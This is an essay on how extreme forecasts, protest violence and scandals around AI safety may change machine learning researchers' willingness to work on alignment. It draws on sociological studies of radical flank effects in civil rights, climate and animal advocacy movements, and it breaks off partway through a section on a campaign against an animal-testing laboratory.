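# How controversial associations change machine learning researchers' willingness to engage with alignment

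## The question and the two competing predictions

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI. An alignment project might train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, or search the inside of a neural network for signs of deception. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition that covers an AI's "goals, values, and behaviours", but cautions that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Most current work therefore deals only with behaviour.

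According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), people who speak of alignment often disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as what properties it should have. In the plainest sense, which the paper calls task reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what people want, and few engineers would object to that. Other people use the word for work against existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A machine learning researcher may welcome work on task reliability but dismiss work on existential risk.

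Mainstream machine learning researchers publish at the main machine learning venues, such as the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and did not enter the field through AI safety. Alignment depends on them because they review its papers and supervise most of the doctoral students who might work on it, whom alignment teams hope to hire. University researchers can also publish what company staff sometimes cannot. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what employees could publish from around 2022. One former employee remembered OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. If researchers outside the companies stay away from alignment, the companies end up checking much of their own work.

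Engagement can mean reading alignment papers, citing them, working on the subject, supervising students in it or endorsing it in public. These acts differ greatly in the effort and professional risk they involve, and a study may measure only one of them.

The associations that might put researchers off fall into four kinds. The oldest is extreme claims, above all forecasts that AI will kill everyone. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, charging that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and how Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, agreed in public that AI could kill all humans. The second kind, extreme tactics, is more recent. Protesters have blocked the entrances of AI companies, and a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,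 in April 2026, according to federal charges covered in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The third kind is people and communities that many researchers dislike, such as transhumanists, who want technology to carry humans beyond their biological limits, and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* portrays the AI safety field as a closed circle, founded on the idea that a small group of very smart people can save the world. The last kind is scandal, such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a leading donor to effective altruist causes.

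These kinds differ in what a sensible researcher could learn from them. Someone with the right training can examine the argument behind an extinction forecast, but a firebomb or a donor's fraud carries no information about whether a training method works. Researchers who avoid alignment because they find the arguments weak are using ordinary scientific judgement, but from outside they look much the same as researchers who are reacting to who else believes in it rather than to the work itself.

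### What counts as a radical flank

Sociologists who study protest have long worked on a version of this problem. The radical flank is the part of a movement that outsiders see as more extreme than the rest, and the moderate faction is the part with milder aims or methods. A radical flank effect is a change in support for the moderate faction caused by the radical flank, positive if support rises and negative if it falls.

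Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, define a radical flank as a group whose agenda or tactics are perceptibly more radical than those of other groups in the movement. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, include a third criterion, which covers beliefs, choice of words and openness to compromise. Extinction forecasts would count as a radical agenda and the firebomb as a radical tactic. A donor's fraud is neither, so the best evidence on scandal comes from research on reputations rather than movements.

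Whether a group counts as radical depends on the audience. Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", ties the labels "radical" and "moderate" in *Radical Flank Effects* to the legitimacy that outside audiences grant to a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, an essay from inside the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, classes PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, as radical, and its author's own work on cheap safeguards for AI companies as moderate. Yet after the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI had to distance itself from someone more extreme. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reports that PauseAI condemned the violence and said that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server and had no other involvement. To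 a machine learning researcher who thinks talk of extinction is silly, Redwood may look radical as well.

One commenter on the Redwood essay pointed out that a person can hold moderate beliefs without adopting moderate strategies, and vice versa. This mix is common in alignment. Hubinger, for example, says that AI could kill everybody, but he leads technical research inside a company, which is a very moderate method. Simpson and colleagues presented their participants with radicals and moderates in separate organisations with separate names. A researcher who looks at alignment may instead find a single colleague who makes the radical claim and uses the moderate method, and the radical claim is unlikely to make that colleague seem mild by comparison.

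### Contrast and assimilation

The optimistic prediction rests on contrast. When people learn about the radical flank, they compare the moderate faction with it, so the moderate faction seems less extreme than before, though it hasn't changed. Most people think of themselves as reasonable and identify with those who resemble them, so they identify more with the moderate faction once it seems more reasonable. Identification here means feeling similar to a group or on its side. Simpson and colleagues expect identification to increase support, as do Dasch and colleagues. The results of Simpson and colleagues' two online experiments favoured contrast.

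The pessimistic prediction rests on assimilation, in which observers group the moderates with the radicals and their bad impression of the radicals spreads to the moderates. The moderate faction then looks more extreme than it would have alone, so observers identify with it less and support it less. Simpson and colleagues call this "guilt by association".

Both chains of steps are plausible, and people who argue about alignment's reputation can usually find an anecdote for whichever they prefer. Psychologists have made more progress by asking what determines which one occurs. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, start from the idea that every evaluation needs a mental picture of the thing being judged and another of the standard it is compared with. Information that enters the picture of the thing itself draws the judgement towards that information (assimilation), while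 information that enters the standard pushes the judgement away (contrast).

A reminder of a scandal can lower trust in a group while raising trust in other individual members. In *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, Schwarz and Bless (1992) asked some of 32 university students to recall politicians who had been involved in a scandal. Those students rated politicians in general as less trustworthy than the other students did, but rated three specific politicians as more trustworthy. A disgraced politician belongs to the category "politicians", so he lowers the rating of the category. He is a different person from each of the three, so he serves only as a comparison that makes them look better. The sample was very small, but Bless, Igou and colleagues found the same two effects in *Reducing context effects by adding context information*.

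If this carries over to alignment, the two predictions are less opposed than they appear. A scandal could lower a professor's opinion of "AI safety people" while raising their opinion of the sober alignment researcher in the next office. A survey of the same department would then show harm if it asked about the field and benefit if it asked about named researchers or particular papers. Both results matter because they bear on different kinds of engagement. A reviewer judges one paper, while a student choosing a thesis topic judges the field, because its label will stay on their record for years.

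Several other things tip the balance, and Schwarz and Bless review experiments on each:

- Salient boundaries produce contrast. First-year students recalled a good or bad event from the past two years, and their satisfaction with their current lives moved in the same direction as the event. When the instructions added the words "before you came to the university", satisfaction moved in the opposite direction.
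- Shared labels produce assimilation. Ratings of two people's attractiveness drew together if both had the same college major and moved apart if they did not.
- Loose, varied categories take in more than tight ones, so a stray bad example is more likely to colour them.
- An extreme example, which has little in common with the thing under judgement, tends to produce contrast. A milder one tends to produce assimilation.

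None of these experiments tested scientists judging a research field, so applying the results to alignment is guesswork. People use "alignment" to mean many incompatible things, and a category that loose favours assimilation. A firebomb has almost nothing in common with a paper on the internals of a neural network, which favours contrast. An extinction forecast, however, shares a vocabulary with the technical paper, often a funder, and sometimes an author. On this reasoning, the forecasts may do alignment more harm among researchers than the violence does, even though most people would find the violence far worse.

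Timing also matters. Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour contrast because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. They suggest that with a longer gap, an observer might carry the impression of the radicals over into the judgement of the moderates. Schwarz and Bless describe how a face looked better when people saw it after less attractive faces, but worse when they saw it paired with an unattractive one. Researchers rarely encounter alignment in the quick succession that favours contrast. They come across a doom-laden interview one year and an alignment submission to review the next, or they find radicals and moderates in the same news story.

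### Attention, colleagues and opponents

Contrast and assimilation both assume that the observer has already noticed the moderate faction, but often people notice it only because of the radicals. Coxon's resignation drew national coverage, including *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026). Ough reports that within days dozens of members of the US Congress were calling for action and that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had spoken in Parliament of AI's risks to national security. Some researchers who had never thought about alignment presumably read something about it that week. Such attention can help even if every reader dislikes the messenger, as long as some of them then look at the work. It probably matters less among machine learning researchers than among politicians, since nearly everyone in the field must have heard of alignment by 2026.

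Radicals can also affect support for moderates by changing what people believe others think. An observer who thinks that everyone else finds the radicals appalling may conclude that everyone else prefers the moderates, and may then feel safer supporting them. Simpson and colleagues measured how much support people thought others would give, and found that this accounted for part of the effect in their climate experiment. They treat the result as suggestive only, because people also project their own opinions onto others, and the data cannot show which way the influence runs. Among researchers, beliefs about others could just as well reduce support. A professor who has no objection to alignment may still believe that the hiring committee does, and may steer a student elsewhere. If enough professors do this, each sees the others staying away and takes it as proof of disapproval, so the stigma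 can persist after the opinions that caused it have faded. This is an example of what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, where many people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that few others do.

Opponents may also merge the two factions on purpose. Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* describes how radicals become an "easy strawman" for politicians and regulators who want to resist change. Simpson and colleagues expect that if opponents convince the public, accurately or not, that the two factions are one group, any positive effect will weaken and could turn negative. Something like this is already happening with AI. After the attack on Altman's home, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "the doomers" needed to look seriously at what they had helped to incite. The newspaper defined the word as a name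 for an influential community that studies and warns about extreme outcomes from superintelligent AI. The headline of Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, went on to call the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer", so the same word is now used for a man accused of arson and for people who write technical papers.

Treating separate groups as one is most convincing when they have some real ties. In the dispute over Coxon, the researcher Parker Thayer argued that the people who amplified the warning belonged to the same overlapping funding networks as the AI companies. Ough notes that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose fortunes support two of those networks, are investors in Anthropic. Thayer inferred a sophisticated publicity operation, which goes well beyond that fact. But a machine learning researcher who is told that alignment,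 effective altruism and Anthropic are one crowd will find enough shared names to make the claim believable.

Moderates can respond by distancing themselves from radicals. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, told the reporters that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack, and that preventing radicalisation had to be an active, continuing effort. Simpson and colleagues think that such explicit distancing could strengthen contrast. But it may have a less obvious drawback, which a German experiment described by Schwarz and Bless illustrates. Participants answered a question that reminded them of a highly respected politician and of the fact that his office kept him out of party politics. They then rated his party lower, because the reminder had led them to exclude him from their picture of it. A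 respected researcher who says "I work on reliability, I have nothing to do with those alignment people" may similarly protect their own standing but make alignment look worse.

### Why researchers may not react like the public

Most studies of radical flanks test members of the general public, who read a short description of a group they know little about. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, can judge the work itself. Bless and colleagues found that both assimilation and contrast weakened when participants had other politicians in mind besides the one untrustworthy example. A researcher who has read thirty alignment papers has plenty of other examples, so one lurid news story should change their opinion very little in either direction.

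Knowing about a scandal affects people's reactions differently from knowing about the field. In *When political expertise moderates the impact of scandals on young adults' judgments*, Régner (2005) predicted that people who knew a political scandal well would show both assimilation and contrast, and that people who knew little about it would show neither. The results tended to support this. "Expert" is therefore too coarse a word, because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of knowledge. The strongest reactions should come from researchers who closely follow disputes about AI on social media but have never read an alignment paper, and there are probably quite a few of them.

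Expertise also changes which arguments work. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a forum post by a supporter of such advocacy, argues that persuasion is very ineffective on people with high domain knowledge and that machine learning researchers want "scientifically supported" arguments. The Redwood essay similarly reports from experience that staff at AI companies know enough to challenge individual steps of an argument, and that they judge its author harshly if it turns out to be flimsy. A claim that alarms a member of the public into signing a petition can make a specialist lose respect for its author. In that case the specialist is reacting to the quality of the argument, and a more respectable messenger would not have made it convincing.

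The consequences of a controversial association also differ between participants in these studies and machine learning researchers. Simpson and colleagues asked people in one experiment whether they would attend an event or sign a petition. Dasch and colleagues asked about joining protests, giving money and sharing posts. Someone can agree to all of these without making a lasting commitment. A doctoral student who takes up alignment commits several years to it, then depends on reviewers and hiring committees who may view the subject unfavorably. The student can like alignment research very much and identify with the people who do it, but still decide not to work on it.

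The difference between bystanders, who watch a conflict from outside, and targets, whose own conduct the movement criticises, may matter most. In the climate experiment of Simpson and colleagues, some participants read about activists who threw stones and bottles at the cars of fossil fuel companies' employees. The participants came from a general survey panel and read the description as bystanders, whereas an employee whose car had been hit would have read it as a target. Machine learning researchers are in a milder version of that employee's position whenever someone says that their field is building a machine that may kill everyone.

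Contrast with radicals is less likely to lead to support among the targets of a movement's criticism. The moderate faction may look milder next to the radicals but still tell targets that something is wrong with their life's work, and people find it harder to identify with their critics. Dasch and colleagues expected radical flank effects mainly among people who already sympathise with a cause, reasoning that opponents will not join a movement whatever its tactics. Many machine learning researchers start out as neither sympathisers nor opponents, and criticism of their work could push them towards opposition before they compare the factions.

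Targeting researchers can also work in the moderates' favour. People under pressure look for someone to deal with, and they welcome a critic with a workable proposal more than one who tries to shut their work down. Researchers might then engage as part of a bargain, without any rise in identification. This requires that they feel the pressure, and a professor who works on protein folding, for example, may feel none.

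### A worked decision

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine, and why they are hard to tell apart afterwards. Suppose that a researcher is deciding whether to start an alignment project and does so if

*chance of good work × its value > chance that colleagues take the researcher for an extremist × the cost of that.*

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the chance of good work is 0.3 and its value is 10, so the left side is 3. Suppose the chance of a bad reputation is 0.5 and its harm is 4, so the right side is 2. Because 3 is greater than 2, the researcher starts the project.

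If a scandal raises the chance of a bad reputation from 0.5 to 0.9, the right side becomes 3.6 and the researcher drops the idea. The tipping point is 0.75, so a smaller scandal that left the chance below that would have had no visible effect. Stigma can therefore grow for some time without reducing engagement, then seem to reduce it suddenly.

The topic later becomes more useful, perhaps because better models have made the experiments easier to run or companies have begun to need the results. The chance of good work rises from 0.3 to 0.6, which raises the left side from 3 to 6, while the right side stays at 3.6. The researcher now engages, although the stigma is unchanged. Growing uptake of alignment therefore does not show that the stigma has fallen, and shrinking uptake could mean only that the topic has become less promising.

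The outcome also depends on who is deciding. A doctoral student with the same chances might stand to lose 7 rather than 4, because the student has no permanent job to fall back on. At the start the right side is 3.5, already more than 3, so the student stays out. After the scandal it is 6.3. When the topic becomes useful the left side rises to 6, which is enough to bring the professor in but not the student. The number of alignment papers would go up over this period, but that count would not show that the student had stayed out.

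In this calculation, contrast lowers the chance of a bad reputation, while assimilation and deliberate merging raise it. That chance is the researcher's own estimate of what colleagues would think, so pluralistic ignorance can keep it at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.2. The calculation treats reputation and the prospect of good work as separate, but a bad association probably affects both, so a researcher who dislikes what alignment is associated with also starts to doubt that good work can be done in the field.

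Measuring the effect of the stigma itself would require holding the work fixed and changing only its associations. This is possible in principle because alignment overlaps with older topics. The Singapore Consensus describes a robust AI system as one that continues to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including attempts to trick it into producing harmful text, and its working definition of alignment is "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A paper on such tricks could therefore be presented as work on either robustness or alignment. If researchers were less willing to review it, cite it or assign a student to it when the title said "alignment", the difference would be the effect of the name.

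## Studies of real movements: civil rights, climate and animal advocacy

Researchers studying real movements can't hold the moderates' work fixed and change only whom they are associated with. Instead, they compare places near a riot with places far from one, or people who heard a lot about a blockade with people who heard little. They have measured the moderates' success in different ways, including donations, votes, survey answers and whether governments fell, and much of their disagreement comes from that choice. None of them measured engagement with a research field, but a few of the audiences they studied, such as foundation staff and university administrators, resemble machine learning researchers more than the general public does.

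### Donations to civil rights organisations

The idea of a positive radical flank effect grew out of research on the American civil rights movement. Haines tested the popular belief that militant Black activists did the movement more harm than good in the 1960s. He did so by tracking funding, most fully in his 1988 book *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) describes Haines's method.

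Haines arranged seven organisations from the most moderate to the most radical. The National Urban League and the NAACP were at the moderate end, and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) were at the radical end, with Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference next to them. He collected figures on what each received from 1952 to 1970 from outside donors, including individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations, social clubs and the government. If donors gave the moderates more as the radicals became prominent, he took that as a positive radical flank effect.

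The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and income for the movement as a whole grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965 the income of SNCC and CORE fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He made a similar argument about legislation. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, and Congress passed both during a racial crisis, when refusing to deal with moderates would have meant dealing with angrier activists.

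The data are poor. Morgan points out that 46% of the income figures are estimated or missing. Haines thought that the growing appeal of the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers made white people readier to accept the moderates, but neither group is among the seven whose income he analysed.

A larger problem is that the donors may have had other reasons to give. At the Ford Foundation, one of the richest donors, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. This rise fits Haines's account, but the foundation also came under new leadership in those years, and its staff were pressing for more work on racial justice. Either could have raised the grants even without SNCC, although the new leaders may themselves have been reacting to the riots.

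How Ford divided its grants is better evidence of contrast. Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement* reports that by far the largest went to the Urban League and the NAACP, and that one programme officer described a preference for "rational" and "constructive" programmes over "the man in the street". The officer was judging the moderates against a rougher alternative and liked them better for it, but that doesn't show that Ford would have given them less without that alternative.

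Donors also have a motive that researchers lack. A foundation that fears unrest can fund moderates, hoping to draw support away from radicals, whether or not its officers admire the moderates' work. A professor who dislikes extinction forecasts gets no similar benefit from supervising an alignment thesis. Haines's result is therefore better evidence of how alignment's funders might react to a radical flank than of how researchers might.

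### News coverage and votes

Violent protest looks much worse for a movement when the measure is votes. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, separating nonviolent protests from those in which the protesters themselves used violence. He used the Democratic share of the presidential vote in 1964, 1968 and 1972 as the outcome, because by then the Democrats were the party of civil rights.

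Wasow classed a county as exposed if a protest had taken place within 100 miles during the two years before the election, because local media would probably have covered it. The analysis compared each county with itself over time, which removes the influence of county characteristics that stay the same, and adjusted for ones that change, such as income, unemployment and education. County totals don't show how individual residents voted, so Wasow repeated the analysis for counties that were at least 90% white, where the total is close to the white vote. A nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, while a nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the data and the model.

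The places where riots happened may have been drifting towards the Republicans anyway, so Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of the riots from that drift. After King's assassination on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests followed within the month, about 95% of them in the first week. Rain keeps people indoors whatever their politics, so places where it rained that week had fewer riots for a reason unrelated to their residents' views on civil rights. Using only the differences in rioting that rainfall predicted, Wasow estimated that violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in the mostly white counties.

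Rain at the start of April or after the 11th, when there were few protests, was not associated with a change in the vote, as it should have been if rainy places simply voted differently. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure. Its size is less certain, because a plain comparison of counties near and far from the April riots gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, less than a third of the rainfall estimate. A week's rain also falls on whole regions at once, so the many counties in the analysis amount to far fewer independent tests.

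Even the smaller estimated effects could have decided a close election. Wasow simulated the 1968 presidential election 10,000 times without the April violence, assuming that the violence had reduced the Democratic vote share by about two points in each exposed county. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the runs.

Very few voters saw a protest in person, so Wasow looked at what they would have read. In 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, mentions of civil rights rose and fell with nonviolent protest, and mentions of riots with violent protest. A day of nonviolent protest helped predict the next day's headlines and speeches in Congress. Wasow also collected 3,213 articles about 500 randomly chosen protests. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about nonviolent events, and "shot" was about three times as common in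 articles about violent ones.

More attention did not mean more sympathy. Violence by protesters brought more and longer articles in the New York Times, placed nearer the front page, but in the wider sample of newspapers the articles were about disorder. When police attacked peaceful marchers, reporters kept writing about rights. Opinion polls showed a similar pattern. In mid-1963, 48% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem, up from about 5% the previous December. By August 1967, 41% named crime, riots and similar threats to order. Wasow had no county-level data on news content, so the study cannot show that the coverage caused the votes, only that the two are consistent with each other.

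The result may also be specific to its period. Wasow notes that more than 750 Black-led protests turned violent in those years and that a smaller number might have had a different effect or none. The political scientist Ryan Enos, whom Blei quotes in an article on the study, warned that racial attitudes are "broadly different today" and that the destruction of the 1960s was far greater than anything more recent. Still, research on environmental politics has produced a similar finding. In *Social Movement Theory Perspectives on Group Mobilisation, Radicalisation, and Violent Extremism*, a review for the British research centre CREST, Salman, Marsden and Lewis (2025) cite Farrer and Klein's 2022 study of environmental sabotage among the evidence that violent flanks can reduce support for associated parties.

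Wasow's and Haines's findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because a vote for the Democrats doesn't measure support for the NAACP. A white moderate who was frightened by the riots could vote for Nixon and still think well of the Urban League. The audiences also differ. People who have to deal with a disturbance may make concessions to end it, while people who only read about it vote for candidates who promise order. Wasow reviews studies in which officials and business leaders responded to violence with concessions. Fording found that violence led to higher welfare spending under some conditions, and Skrentny found that the sense of crisis moved white elites in politics and business towards affirmative action.

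In a 2006 study that Wasow cites, Rojas found that the more disruptive Black-led campus protests were, the harder they made it for allies in the administration to support the movement's agenda. Those allies were already sympathetic, but they had to defend their position to colleagues. A professor who privately thinks alignment is worthwhile is in much the same position after an embarrassing headline, and may find it harder to support the work even if their own opinion hasn't changed.

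### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

Studies of one country can't show whether its history was typical. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. It examined whether campaigns did better or worse when an armed group was fighting at the same time, either as an offshoot of the campaign or as a separate force in the same country. A campaign counted as successful only if it reached all of its stated goals within a year of its peak and had made a real difference to the outcome.

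| Armed group | Campaigns | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Separate from the campaign | 19 | 53% |
| Grew out of the campaign | 29 | 41% |

Overall, campaigns with an armed flank succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 60% for those without one. The difference was not statistically significant, even in ten further analyses that adjusted for factors such as level of democracy, state strength and population size. Chenoweth and Schock conclude that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite violent flanks but seldom because of them.

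These 106 cases are too few to prove that radical flanks make no difference, though people sometimes cite them as proof. Campaigns with a radical flank succeeded in 22 of 48 cases, against 35 of 58 without one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 33 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so the data are compatible with a large harm but not a large benefit. Chenoweth and Schock call the results only suggestive. They add that a null result could hide real effects that cancel out, because a flank might help in one country and hurt in another, or might protect marchers from the police and scare away new recruits in the same campaign.

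Their case studies show this mixture. Armed groups mostly hurt the campaigns in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa between 1952 and 1961. They both helped and hurt the campaigns in the Philippines between 1983 and 1986 and in South Africa between 1983 and 1994, and those two campaigns won.

The lower success rate for flanks that grew out of the campaign is weak evidence, because it is significant only at a lenient threshold and disappears after controlling for other factors. It is consistent with the psychology of assimilation, since an offshoot clearly belongs to the campaign. In alignment, the most alarming claims tend to come from people inside the field. A company researcher who predicts human extinction is much harder to treat as an outsider than a protester with no technical background.

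The difference in participation was clearer. After adjusting for the country's population, campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without one. Larger campaigns were much more likely to succeed, so an armed flank could do harm indirectly by discouraging people from taking part. But Chenoweth and Schock had the necessary figures for only 61 campaigns, and they warn that activists may instead have taken up arms because too few people were taking part.

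Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, used a later version of the same dataset and found that a radical flank made state repression more likely and harsher. Fewer people took part after the repression, but the flank did not necessarily hold back the campaign's overall progress. Both studies link flanks to lower participation and neither finds a reliable effect on the outcome, although they are often set against each other. They differ mostly in what they measured. Chenoweth and Schock recorded one final outcome for each campaign, while Tompkins used data that follow campaigns from year to year, so repression, turnout and partial progress can be distinguished. Tompkins also looked only at flanks that shared the campaign's goals, whereas Chenoweth and Schock included any armed group in the country, even one with a different purpose.

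Different definitions of success also explain an apparent conflict between two analyses. Salman and colleagues describe an analysis by Belgioioso and colleagues of 109 mostly nonviolent campaigns, in which those with a terrorist fringe were more likely to make gains, particularly if the campaign had a hierarchy and a central leadership. The proposed explanation is that a government will make concessions to moderates if that helps it sideline the violent fringe. Chenoweth and Schock counted every partial gain as a failure. Both analyses could therefore be right if a violent fringe makes concessions more likely without making complete victory more likely. Alignment has no central leadership that could make such a bargain with the machine learning community or hold its own radicals to it.

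In a later review of the field, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (2023), Chenoweth judges that organised armed violence appears to lower the chances of otherwise nonviolent movements, while the effects of unarmed violence, such as rioting, are more ambiguous. All of this evidence concerns methods. Chenoweth and Schock deliberately chose campaigns whose goals were already extreme, to keep differences in goals from confusing the comparison. Their results may help explain how a firebombing affects alignment, but they provide no evidence about the effect of an extinction forecast.

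### Radical demands

Alignment's radicals are mostly extreme in their claims rather than their methods, and movements of that kind have been studied much less. Chenoweth and Schock summarise several American examples. In a 1975 study of the women's liberation movement, Freeman found that socialist and lesbian feminist groups, whose aims went well beyond the mainstream's, increased the bargaining power of the National Organization for Women. Labour historians found that employers and politicians began to negotiate over the eight-hour day and collective bargaining only after more radical socialist organisations had mobilised. In the Texas women's movement, McCammon, Bergner and Arch found that moderates gained an opening to appeal to politicians by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals.

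Rohlinger's 2005 study of the American movement against abortion most directly separates the effects of a movement's claims from those of its methods. Moderate organisations could benefit when more rigid groups used extreme rhetoric, but had to distance themselves or suffer when those groups used violence. The psychology of categories suggested the reverse for alignment, where extinction forecasts seemed likely to do more harm than violence. However, Rohlinger's moderates were trying to win over the public and politicians, who do not check a movement's claims as a specialist would.

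These are mostly single cases, and scholars tend to write about movements where something interesting happened. Gamson avoided that bias in his 1975 study by randomly sampling 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945. He found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant group shared their general interests.

The mechanism also may not fit alignment. Radical demands help moderates in these examples because the other side has to settle with somebody. If socialists want to take over the factory, an eight-hour day looks like a modest concession. An extinction forecast is a prediction, and a researcher can reject it without offering anything in its place. Someone who has just heard a colleague predict certain doom may find a 5% estimate reasonable by comparison, but a good reviewer will still ask how it was derived.

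The forecasts sometimes come with a demand, such as a halt to AI development, and in those cases the labour example fits better. Asking developers to test their models for deception is a small request compared with a halt, so company managers and regulators have a reason to listen to the moderates. A university researcher who trains small models has much less reason to listen, because nobody is threatening to stop that work.

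### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The most direct test of a radical flank in a real campaign comes from Britain. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a climate group that uses civil disobedience, climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on and off for a week. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample on 4 November, three days before the blockade began, and the same people again from 14 November. Of the 1,741 people in the first round, 1,415 also answered the second. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the research in 2024.

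People answered questions about how much they knew about Just Stop Oil, how much they supported and identified with Friends of the Earth (a much more moderate environmental organisation), and whether they supported climate policies. Between the two rounds, the share who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

A rise like this proves little on its own, because the United Nations climate conference COP27 opened on 6 November and filled the news for the same two weeks. The research group therefore tested whether people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also showed a larger rise in identification with Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.14 points more identification and 0.09 points more support, and chance alone would rarely produce links this strong.

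The effect was small, however. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points. Multiplying that by 0.14 gives a gain in identification of about 0.03 points, but the actual gain was 0.08. The same calculation for support gives a gain of about 0.02 points, compared with an actual gain of 0.06. So even if the whole link is causal, the blockade accounts for only about a third of the improvement in Friends of the Earth's standing, and COP27 or something else must account for the rest.

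It is harder to say whether the link is causal. The blockade was national news, so the researchers had no control group of otherwise identical people who hadn't heard about it. The people whose awareness rose most had in effect selected themselves. They may have followed the news most closely that fortnight, and so also seen more of COP27 and of environmental organisations in general. Or they may already have been growing more sympathetic to the environmental cause, and paid more attention to Just Stop Oil for that reason.

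Social Change Lab reasonably replies that if general climate news were responsible, people whose awareness rose most should also have become more supportive of climate policy. They did not, and the trend was slightly in the opposite direction, though this could be due to chance. This counts against the simplest version of the COP27 explanation, but news could still have raised the profile of climate organisations without changing anyone's mind about policy.

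The survey may also have produced some of the contrast it measured. It asked about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth one after the other, which the researchers acknowledge could make the difference between them look starker than it does in ordinary life. The first round may also have led some participants to follow the blockade more closely.

Support rose for a named moderate organisation but not for the policies it campaigns for. For alignment, this difference matters more than the size of either result. It resembles the split Schwarz and Bless found between ratings of individual politicians and of politicians as a class. If researchers react the same way, a provocative protest could improve the reputation of one moderate alignment group while leaving researchers no more willing to work on alignment, or even less willing.

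People who knew more about Just Stop Oil were more supportive of climate policy if they identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, and less supportive if they identified with it weakly. This pattern was clear in comparisons between people with different overall levels of awareness, but too weak to be sure of in changes over the two weeks. It may therefore reflect who pays attention to Just Stop Oil rather than anything the blockade did. If the effect is real, a radical flank's effect on machine learning researchers would depend on how many of them were already sympathetic.

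The research group wrote its summary for effective altruists, many of whom it had found sceptical of radical tactics because these might damage a field's reputation. Its results gave them some reason to worry less, but the group thought the effect might work best in large movements, where people can easily tell the radicals from the moderates. Most British adults can see that Friends of the Earth did not block the motorway, but few machine learning researchers could say as confidently which alignment organisations endorse which forecasts.

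A disruptive campaign can vary in whom it disrupts. Social Change Lab's earlier polling, in April 2022, found no sign that Just Stop Oil had lowered support for climate policy. The group was then blocking oil depots, which caused the public less trouble. The researchers suggest that this explains why the later results differed, though they did not test it. The drivers stuck on the M25 were bystanders who had become targets, but a national sample contains too few of them to show how they felt about Friends of the Earth afterwards.

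### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Studies of animal advocacy come closer to the situation of people whose work is a movement's target. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty began in Britain as a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a laboratory that tested products on animals, and spread to other countries. Salman and colleagues summarise research by Ellefsen (2018), who interviewed activists, defence solicitors, police and the campaign's opponents, and observed trials and events. Part of the campaign held marches and demonstrations, openly and mostly within the law. Another part worked underground, and people linked to the campaign used sabotage, arson and letter bombs.

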